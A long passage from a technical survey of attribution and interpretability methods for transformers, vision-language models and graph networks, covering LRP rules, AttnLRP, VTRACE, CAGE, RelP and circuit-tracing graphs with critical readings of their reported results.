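Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Suppose f = a·v, with a = 0.5 and v = 4, so the output is 2. If each factor's relevance is its value times the derivative of f with respect to it, a and v each get 0.5·4 = 2. The total is 4, twice the output, because scaling both factors by t scales the product by t², and the derivative of t²·f(a, v) with respect to t at t = 1 is 2f. Giving each factor half of the output's relevance restores conservation, meaning that the total equals the output. So does treating one factor as a constant and giving all the relevance to the other.

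Layer normalisation has the opposite problem. Doubling all its inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, so the scores nearly vanish. Ali and colleagues prove that

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x]))·Σ_i R(y_i)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

Softmax is harder to fix because part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. If all N scores are zero, every weight is still 1/N. Ali and colleagues show that the error in gradient × input for a whole attention head depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token features. This covariance is rarely zero, since the scores are computed from those features. On the digit classifier, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output being explained.

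### Chefer and colleagues: relevance combined with attention

The first attempts covered only part of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads and stopped the backward pass at the heads, so the input tokens got no scores. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used a Taylor expansion for softmax and divided the constant term equally among the inputs.

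Chefer and colleagues propagated relevance through all the layers. They also changed how they divided it at skip connections, where proportional division can give scores much larger than the relevance being divided. If a skip connection adds 101 and −100, the output is 1, and dividing its relevance of 1 in proportion gives scores of 101 and −100. Their normalisation instead divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input's total, which gives about 0.502 and 0.498. This keeps the scores small but gives a positive score to the input that lowered the sum. They used the same normalisation for matrix products, where it divides the relevance evenly.

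Their method then combines the relevance R_b of each attention matrix with its gradient ∇A_b, keeps only the positive part, averages over heads and multiplies the layers together as in rollout:

- Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺
- C = Ā₁ · Ā₂ · … · Ā_B

The explanation is the row of C for the special token that the model uses for classification. Unlike rollout, it depends on the chosen class, but it leaves out evidence against that class. The final scores are also no longer shares of the output, because the method multiplies relevance by a gradient.

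In 2020, Chefer and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 ImageNet images by masking pixels and measuring the accuracy of an image transformer. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, where lower accuracy means a better explanation, accuracy averaged 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 41.9% with LRP using the z⁺ rule. The LRP maps hardly changed with the class. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, where higher accuracy is better, the average was 54.2% with their method and 53.1% with rollout. Using only the last attention layer made the results worse by less than two points, so most of the benefit came from weighting attention by relevance and gradients rather than from combining the layers.

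### Ali and colleagues: weights as constants

Ali and colleagues took a simpler approach. Once the network has made its prediction, they treat the attention weights as constants, so attention becomes an ordinary linear layer:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i·A_ji / Σ_k x_k·A_jk)·R(y_j)

One method of propagating relevance through a transformer treats the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation as constants. This needs no special code. The user tells the software not to differentiate them, then runs gradient × input as usual.

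This restores conservation apart from biases, but the explanation no longer covers how the model computed its attention weights. Suppose a head copies a name from earlier in a sentence because a verb's query matches the name's key. The name receives relevance through its value, but the verb gets none for its part in selecting the name.

In the 2022 tests, the two rules together gave the best results on all nine datasets, which included reviews, tweets, molecules and digits. The normalisation rule accounted for most of the improvement. On the SST-2 film reviews, the area under the curve was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with constant attention weights, 0.907 with constant divisors and 0.908 with both. The attention rule helped more when the researchers removed the least relevant words first. The output error was then 2.10 for gradient × input, 1.78 with constant divisors and 1.56 with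 both rules.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also lacked LRP rules in the feed-forward blocks, using them only in the attention blocks. The usual fix is the identity rule, which passes all the relevance of an activation function's output to its single input.

### AttnLRP: relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also assigns relevance to the queries and keys. It has three rules for the difficult operations:

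- Product of weights and values: R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji·v_ip·R(o_jp) / (2·o_jp + ε), where p runs over the features of the value. The values receive the other half.
- Softmax: R(s_i) = s_i·(R(A_i) − A_i·Σ_k R(A_k)), for the scores of one receiving token.
- Normalisation: relevance passes through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as a constant divisor.

The even split matches Shapley values with a baseline of zero, as in the earlier example of x₁·x₂. The softmax rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual scores and assigns the constant term to a hidden bias.

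A small attention head with scores of 1.10 and 0 and values of 4 and −4 shows the differences. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 3 − 1 = 2.

| Rule | Relevance of the two values | Relevance of the two scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3, −1 | 1.65, 0 | 3.65 |
| Constant attention weights | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Even split, identity rule for softmax | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2 |
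| AttnLRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.82, 0 | 1.82 |

The identity rule in the third row conserves relevance but assigns −0.5 to a score of zero. If the dot product that produced this score summed 2 and −2, dividing −0.5 between them in proportion would mean dividing by zero. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the method by Chefer and colleagues uses the identity rule, and sharing the constant term equally causes the same problem. When a language model answered a question about Mount Everest, both approaches produced relevance scores of up to 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids these extreme values because it never assigns relevance to a score of zero, but the hidden bias absorbs 0.18 of the output.

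A weakness of AttnLRP's softmax rule is that it can assign different relevance to scores that produce the same attention weights. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevance from 0.82 and 0 to 1.57 and −0.75. The even split can also depend on the order of multiplication. In transformer variants that drop the softmax, attention is a product of queries, keys and values, and the output is the same whichever pair is multiplied first. But the values receive half the relevance if the queries and keys are multiplied first, and a quarter if the keys and values are. Total relevance is conserved in each case, so conservation doesn't determine which split is right.

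Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and a random order scores about zero. "Gradient-weighted rollout" is a later, simpler version of Chefer and colleagues' method, without LRP.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
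|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, nearly all the improvement over treating attention weights as constant came from using LRP-γ in the linear layers, and propagating through the softmax added only 0.13. On text, where neither method used LRP-γ, AttnLRP had a clearer advantage. AttnLRP also needs only about one backward pass, while methods that suppress each token in turn need a forward pass per token.

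### Experts, gates and positions

Some newer architectures multiply signals in more places. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router uses softmax to set how much each of several feed-forward networks contributes. Achtibat and colleagues tested one such model, Mixtral 8x7B, on questions whose answers appear in a given text. The most relevant token lay in the annotated answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP, but only 50% of the time when attention weights were treated as constants. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no experts, the figures were 94% and 91%. Mixtral's extra softmaxes and gates probably explain the larger gap. However, the test measures plausibility, meaning agreement with the words people marked, and the model may have relied on other words.

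Researchers still hold attention weights constant. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which uses LRP to find influential components inside language models, does this and splits relevance evenly at the multiplicative gates in feed-forward layers. In 2024, Rezaei Jafari and others adapted LRP to Mamba, a state-space model that carries information along a sequence in a running state instead of using attention.

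All these rules ignored word order. Attention treats its tokens as an unordered set, so transformers need a positional encoding to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Older models add a position vector P to each token's embedding E, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input. Many newer ones use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods discarded the position's share of relevance. For added encodings, they recover it with the ε-rule:

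R(P) = P·R(z) / (P + E + ε), where z = P + E

If a token's embedding is 3, its positional encoding is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 8, the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. Explaining only the embedding leaves out the position's 2. For rotary encoding, the rotation in each layer gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. The method then adds up the positive parts of a token's scores from its embedding and from the positions in every layer. Each rule conserves relevance, but the method drops the negative parts, so the final scores may not add up to the output.

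The improvements over AttnLRP were mostly small. When Bakish and colleagues restored tokens in order of relevance for LLaMA 3-8B, their method raised the area under the curve from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On image transformers, their method was consistently better when the least relevant patches were removed first, but worse in half the comparisons when the most relevant were removed first.

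Position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP on LLaMA 3. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that positions carry much of the signal. But with rotary encoding, a position's score is a share of the relevance that reached the token's queries and keys, which also depend on the token's content. The result therefore doesn't show that word order alone explains the predictions that well.

### Attribution across images and text

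Vision-language models process image patches and words together and often write out intermediate reasoning before answering. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attribution methods underrate images in such models. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two recent methods ranked no image patch among the ten most important tokens, while punctuation and the letters of the answer options ranked highly.

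Their method, VTRACE, measures how closely the information that one token sends to another matches the receiver's update, after subtracting the average for image or text tokens. These measurements form a matrix W of direct influences, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. VTRACE then adds up all routes through the sequence, including those through words the model has already written:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

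The constant γ sets the weight given to longer routes. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest route and 2nd when all routes were counted. Finally, VTRACE rescales the image and text scores according to how much masking the image or the text lowers the probability of the response.

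Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested the methods on the MMStar benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting the highest-ranked image patches first and measuring the area under the response's probability curve, where lower is better. VTRACE scored 0.352, AttnLRP 0.384 and rollout 0.439. When they ranked image and text tokens together, the scores were 0.180, 0.219 and 0.273. VTRACE's final rescaling uses the same kind of masking as the test, which may favour it in the joint ranking. The rescaling can't explain the image-only result because it doesn't change the order of the image patches.

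### Using relevance to guide generation

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the image, an error called hallucination. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) used AttnLRP to study this and found that text received most of the relevance, especially when the model was wrong. They then used relevance to change the output as well as explain it, in a method called LIME, which is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

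Before the model produces each token, LIME computes the relevance Φ_i of every input token for that output. It then adjusts the model's keys and values over a few gradient steps, usually seven, to minimize

−(1/|P|)·Σ_{i in P} log [exp(Φ_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(Φ_k/τ)] + λ·D_KL

P is the set of image or audio tokens, the sum over k covers all input tokens, and τ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes high scores from low ones. The first term moves relevance towards the image or audio. D_KL measures how far the adjusted predictions are from the original ones, so the second term limits that difference. The model's weights stay fixed, and LIME discards the adjustments after each token.

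Allouche and Keshet tested small open models on several kinds of hallucination. In the POPE benchmark, a model must say whether a given object is in an image. CHAIR checks captions for objects that aren't in the image. In the audio benchmark, a model must say whether a recording contains a given sound.

| Model and test | Without LIME | With LIME |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy | 79.8% | 87.9% |
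| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE accuracy | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR sentence hallucination rate | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR sentence hallucination rate | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, audio accuracy, random questions | 56.2% | 63.4% |

The POPE figures are averages over questions about MSCOCO images. The best competing method without extra training reached 87.0% on LLaVA, so using relevance gained less than one point over other ways of strengthening the image's influence. LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present, with recall falling from 75.2% to 72%, so hallucination may have fallen partly because the captions mentioned fewer objects overall. Qwen2.5-VL's recall rose slightly, from 55.1% to 56.5%. LIME also slows generation because it differentiates through the relevance calculation for every token.

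The image's share of relevance in LLaVA rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but this is weak evidence that the method works as intended, since LIME optimizes for it directly. Better evidence is that, on 100 images that contained the object in question, the fraction of image relevance inside the object's bounding box rose from 0.27 to 0.35, although LIME was not given the box. A version that was given the box reached 0.37.

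Allouche and Keshet also raised and lowered the relevance of different groups of tokens and found that the model's predictions changed systematically. But they adjusted relevance by changing keys and values, which alters much more than a relevance score, so the result doesn't establish that low image relevance caused the original hallucinations. If AttnLRP underestimates the relevance of images, as Yuan, Wang and colleagues argue, the starting share of 0.10 may also understate how much LLaVA relied on the image.

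## Attribution graphs for language models

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. Suppose a model calculates from the departure and arrival times in the prompt that a train journey takes three hours, states this in its first sentence, and uses the figure in its last. An explanation of the last sentence might give most of the credit to the first sentence and very little to the times in the prompt, even though the figure came from them.

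Attribution graphs track indirect influence. Their nodes are tokens or internal features of the model, and their edges record how strongly one node influences another. Graphs of tokens show how information moves through the text, while graphs of internal features show part of the computation that produces a single token.

### CAGE: from the answer back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call the usual approach row attribution. It scores all earlier tokens for each token of the answer, discards the scores of tokens that the model wrote itself, and adds up the rest. Their own method, CAGE, keeps the discarded scores:

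1. An existing attribution method scores the direct influence of all earlier tokens on each generated token. The scores form a table with one row per generated token.
2. CAGE replaces negative scores with 0 and divides each row by its sum, so the weights of the edges into a generated token add up to 1.
3. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights. The influence of a prompt token on the answer is the total strength of all the paths between them.

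If A is the matrix of edge weights, the sum over paths is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward in the text.

In a graph with one prompt token, one intermediate token and one answer token, the edge from the prompt token to the intermediate token has weight 1 because no other token comes before the intermediate token. If the answer token's raw scores are 1 for the prompt token and 3 for the intermediate token, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Row attribution gives the prompt token only the direct weight of 0.25. CAGE adds the path through the intermediate token, 1 × 0.75, for a total of 1.

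The total would be 1 whatever the positive scores were, because every path back from the answer ends in the prompt. CAGE therefore shows how prompt tokens divide the credit, but can't show how much the answer depended on the prompt overall. A second prompt token makes the result informative:

| Edges into | From prompt token 1 | From prompt token 2 | From intermediate token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate token | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
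| Answer token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Row attribution gives prompt token 1 a score of 0.1 and prompt token 2 a score of 0.2, so it ranks token 2 first. CAGE gives token 1 a score of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and token 2 a score of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, so it ranks token 1 first.

Both parts of step 2 lose information. A sentence that made the answer less likely gets the same 0 as an irrelevant one. Raw scores of 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.5 and 0.5, just as 10 and 10 would. A filler word that hardly depended on the prompt therefore looks as dependent on it as a key figure. Walker and Ewetz argue that without these restrictions, scores flip sign and grow out of control along paths. Their tests mostly support this, although with one base method CAGE did slightly better without the division.

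To measure faithfulness, they deleted prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. They used two datasets: MorehopQA, whose questions require several facts from a long text, and Facts, where the model repeats some of the claims in a list. Testing two models and five base methods on both datasets, with two versions of the deletion score, gave 40 comparisons. CAGE beat row attribution in all 40, by 11% on average. On Math, a set of word problems, it also won all 40 comparisons, across four models, by 16% on average.

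The consistent improvements are weaker evidence than they look, because both deletion scores come from the same deletions and some margins are tiny. For Qwen 3 8B on Facts, one base method's score improved only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better), but another's improved substantially on MorehopQA, from 0.305 to 0.230.

Walker and Ewetz's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40%, comes from a different test. They inserted irrelevant sentences into math problems and counted how many of the original sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. The test measures plausibility, because people decided which sentences should matter. It also favours any method that spreads credit evenly.

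Readers can also infer too much from the graphs. In one example, a model listed facts 2, 3 and 5 from its prompt, and CAGE attributed facts 3 and 5 partly to fact 2. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had listed to avoid repetition. They may be right, but an edge only measures the strength of an influence, and the same edge could appear if fact 2 had only set the format.

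### VTRACE: adding images

VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, uses nearly the same formula to sum paths in vision-language models. Unlike CAGE, it doesn't make each row add up to 1, so its scores aren't shares. If all three edges in the three-token graph had weight 1, the prompt token would score 1 + 1 = 2 for its two paths, and each further intermediate token could double the score.

Prompt tokens in VTRACE can also influence one another. The score of token r, before the final rescaling of image and text, is

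u_r = (1 + In_r)·Out_r

In_r is the strength of all paths that reach r from earlier tokens, and Out_r is the strength of all paths from r to the tokens being explained. A path from an image patch through a word of the question to the answer therefore counts for both the patch and the word.

Summing credit over all paths, instead of counting only direct edges, shifts credit to much earlier tokens. With direct edges alone, 58% of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens just before it. When all paths were included, 75% went to tokens earlier than those 20, and the image's share of the answer's credit rose from 0.7% to 8.5%.

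VTRACE's advantage over AttnLRP on MMStar also held on five other visual reasoning benchmarks. It did better on every one, whether they deleted the highest-ranked tokens from the input or restored them to an empty one. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Tokens ranked and test | AttnLRP | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, deletion (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.338 |
| Image only, insertion (higher is better) | 0.585 | 0.636 |
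| Image and text, deletion | 0.240 | 0.182 |
| Image and text, insertion | 0.549 | 0.614 |

Most of VTRACE's performance comes from summing paths. In a separate test, removing this step lowered its insertion score for image and text from 0.610 to 0.470. The final rescaling uses the same kind of masking as the test, but this matters little, because removing the rescaling lowered the score only to 0.602.

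Yuan and colleagues used AttnLRP in a way that stops tracing relevance when it reaches a generated word, so the comparison doesn't show that VTRACE's edges are better than AttnLRP's. A fairer test would use AttnLRP's scores as edges and sum the paths. Yuan and colleagues did this with another competing method, IFR, and its results improved.

VTRACE also uses fewer computing resources for long responses, because it builds its matrix once, while AttnLRP needs a backward pass for every generated token. At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP used 87 GB.

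The tests removed parts of the input while keeping the wording of the response fixed. They show which patches made the original response probable, but not whether the model would have written different steps or reached a different answer without those patches.

### Activation patching and RelP

A graph of tokens doesn't show which parts of the network carried the influence, but activation patching tests this directly. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes.

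A model given the prompt "Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". In a second prompt, Tom and Anna swap roles. If copying one layer's activation from the second run into the first makes "Tom" more likely than "Anna", that layer carries information about who receives the book.

Patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

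effect ≈ (a_patch − a_original)·∂L/∂a

Here a is a component's activation and L is the output measure, such as the difference between the scores for the two names. RelP, the method by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ, defined so that the component's relevance is a·ρ. This takes the same amount of computation as using the gradient.

A single neuron shows how this can help. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = −1, the factor is 0.16 and the output is −0.16. Swapping in x = 2 raises the output to 1.95, so the true effect is 2.11. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so attribution patching predicts 3 × (−0.083) = −0.25, which has the wrong sign. RelP treats the factor as a constant and predicts 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, which is far too small but has the right sign. The gradient is more accurate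 for very small changes, so RelP's advantage must come from large swaps like this one.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Tom and Anna. The table shows how well attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) correlate with true activation patching for four of the models. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running set of features for each token.

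| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models, all except the one for the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The gains for attention were often small. The paper includes constant attention weights in its list of rules, but these experiments didn't use that rule.

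Agreement was weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. One model isn't enough to tell whether size was the cause, but the result is a reason for caution about much larger models. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so even a value of 0.99 doesn't mean that RelP predicted the sizes of the effects correctly.

### Replacing neurons with features

Even an accurate score for a neuron can be hard to interpret, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse features, which researchers extract by training a second network on a model's activations, tend to be more specific. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

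Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built whole graphs from such features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model.

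This replacement chose the same next token as the 18-layer model on only 50% of test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. They add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the original model's values for that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

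The influence of one feature on another is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A_s→t = a_s·w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s and w_s→t is the total weight of all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. If two features with activations 2 and 1 feed a third through weights 3 and −4, the edges are 6 and −4, and the third feature receives 2. This is gradient × input applied one feature at a time, with the same constants that Ali and colleagues used for LRP in transformers.

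The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what they depend on.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale the weights into each node so they add up to 1, and sum over all paths as CAGE does. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

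### What interventions confirmed

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, which combined to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 of 36. The size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 of 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to exist, but this account doesn't fully explain how they produce the last digit.

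When the 18-layer model completed a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph again showed two paths, one from "sport" and one from Jordan's name. Suppressing either path strongly affected the answer and affected the other path less, as the graph predicted.

Across pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing one feature changed the other's activation. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

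The case studies were fairly lenient tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, held attention fixed and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. The interventions support the broad outline of the graphs much better than they support individual edges.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

In one representative graph, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest had no explained origin. Graphs for unusual prompts can explain much less. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

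Attribution graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention weights, because they treat those weights as fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature on that option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step occurred in the computation of the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

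The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognising a name suppresses features that represent being unable to answer. To explain why the model answered, researchers would need to know why those features were inactive.

Finally, a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output using a different mechanism from the layer's own. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a few early features, which made it easier to read but left out a process that may exist in the original model.

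### Later variants

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and other researchers have since changed most of its parts. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own neurons as nodes and alters only the backward pass, as LRP software does. It therefore needs no error nodes. Because neurons are generally harder to interpret than features, it groups them and automatically describes each group. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the original approach to images with Gemma-3-4b-it, but still relies on human experts to extract the final circuit.

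*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the difference between a base model and the version trained to reason, and treats the new features as interacting through the base model's computation.

Feature graphs can also trace influence through written text, as CAGE was built to do. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's reasoning to build a compact graph for each sentence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents. It adds up feature-level influence by token position to produce a graph of tokens like CAGE's, but with edges that come from the model's internal computation.

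## What the explanations showed in text, molecules and images

The networks that researchers have explained with walks are far smaller than current language models. Most work on problems that people already understand well, so researchers can compare the walks with grammar, chemistry or physics. A match is fairly weak evidence that an explanation is right, though, because a wrong explanation can also agree with what people expect.

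### Sentiment in film reviews

Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer graph convolutional network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews that people rated for sentiment. With two layers, a walk through a sentence's dependency tree covers at most three words. They explained the positive-sentiment score minus the negative-sentiment score, so walks with positive relevance made the prediction more favourable.

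In a sentence with mixed opinions, "the best movies" had positive relevance and "boring pictures" had negative relevance. Schnake and colleagues also explained a bag-of-words model, which ignores grammar and word order, on the same sentence. This model is equivalent to a GNN with no rounds of message passing, so the same method applies. "Like" counted as positive in the bag-of-words model even though it followed "didn't", but not in the GNN.

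A bag-of-words model can't treat "like" differently after "didn't", so part of this contrast was certain in advance. The result for the GNN is more informative because the GNN could have learned to ignore the link between the two words. But one example sentence can't show how reliably it handles negation.

The GNN also misclassified a sarcastic sentence as positive. Most of the relevance was in short, cheerful combinations such as "more entertained", and Schnake and colleagues concluded that the relevant walks were too local to capture the sarcasm. This is plausible, since information in a two-layer network travels only two dependencies before the readout, but the same limit would make the explanation look local for any sentence. A better test of the diagnosis would be to train a deeper network and check whether it recognises the sarcasm.

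In another sentence, the network treated "Hugh Grant" as evidence of positive sentiment and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence of negative sentiment, although neither name expresses an opinion. It presumably learned this bias because Grant's films got better reviews than Bullock's in its training data.

Finding such biases by reading explanations one at a time is slow, so Schnake and colleagues averaged the relevance of each word combination over the whole dataset. They listed the three most positive and three most negative walks with one, two and three different words. Most were sensible. The most negative single words were "vulgar", "gimmicky" and "moot", and the most positive were "solidly", "wonderfully" and "lewis", another name.

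The averages are also less reliable for rare words, which may appear in only one or two sentences. The most negative pairs included "charlie sorry", which Schnake and colleagues interpret as conveying negative emotion. But it is an odd phrase to be typical of bad reviews, and "charlie" is a name, so this could equally be another case of name bias.

### Bonds and dipoles in small molecules

For chemistry, Schnake and colleagues trained a SchNet model with three rounds of message passing on 110,000 molecules from QM9, a standard dataset of small organic molecules with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. On 13,885 other molecules, the model's average error was 0.015 electronvolts for the energy and 0.039 debye for the dipole moment. They defined energy so that a high value means a molecule is hard to break apart.

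The first molecule explained was paracetamol. Most of the relevance was in walks that stayed at one atom or crossed a single link, usually a bond. The carbon ring and the double bonds contributed strongly to the predicted energy, while regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Paracetamol has eleven non-hydrogen atoms, which puts it slightly outside the range of the QM9 training data, where molecules have at most nine.

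The same pattern held across 1,000 molecules from QM9, where the average relevance of a bond rose with its order, from single to double to triple. This agrees with chemistry, because higher-order bonds take more energy to break. SchNet's input contains atom types and distances but no bond types, so Schnake and colleagues concluded that the model had inferred the bond types.

Bond order is fairly easy to infer from the distances between atoms in the input, since a double bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.34 ångströms long and a single bond about 1.54. The result shows that SchNet attributes more energy to short, strong links, as an accurate model should, but not that it represents "double bond" as a separate category.

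When SchNet predicted paracetamol's dipole moment, relevance changed gradually from one side of the molecule to the other, along the direction of the predicted dipole. To test this pattern more widely, Schnake and colleagues scaled 1,000 molecules to the same length along their dipoles and corrected for how many atoms lay at each point. The relevance was concentrated at the two poles. This is consistent with the physics. A dipole moment is a sum of charges multiplied by their positions, so charges farther out along the axis contribute more.

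They also separated paracetamol's dipole walks by the number of edges they crossed. Walks that stayed at one atom reflected the type of atom, including how strongly it attracts electrons. Walks across one edge marked the poles most clearly. Walks across three edges seemed to dampen the one-edge contributions, which would mean the network first makes a local estimate and then corrects it using the wider structure. Atom scores would have hidden this correction by adding the one-edge and three-edge contributions together. But the pattern comes from a single molecule, and nobody has an independent measurement of what three-edge walks should contribute.

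### A joint effect in mutagenic molecules

Whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations) often depends on a group of atoms rather than a single atom. Xiong and colleagues trained a graph isomorphism network on the Mutagenicity dataset, which contains 4,337 molecules, and examined one that the network classified as mutagenic. An NO₂ group together with the aromatic carbon ring next to it was a strong indicator of mutagenicity.

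Atom scores can't show this finding because they make a group's relevance equal to the sum of its atoms' scores, so the joint contribution is always zero. Xiong and colleagues instead added up the relevance of walks and subtracted the relevance of smaller sets, as in the three-node chain earlier. They found strong joint contributions from carbon and nitrogen, and from nitrogen and oxygen. These sets contained all the atoms of each element in the molecule, so the figures alone don't show which carbon atoms were involved.

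Experimental work had already linked this combination of atoms to mutagenicity. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi for this link, but that paper is also the source of the dataset they used. The agreement is therefore not quite independent confirmation, because the network recovered a pattern that chemists had found in much the same data.

### Methane and water

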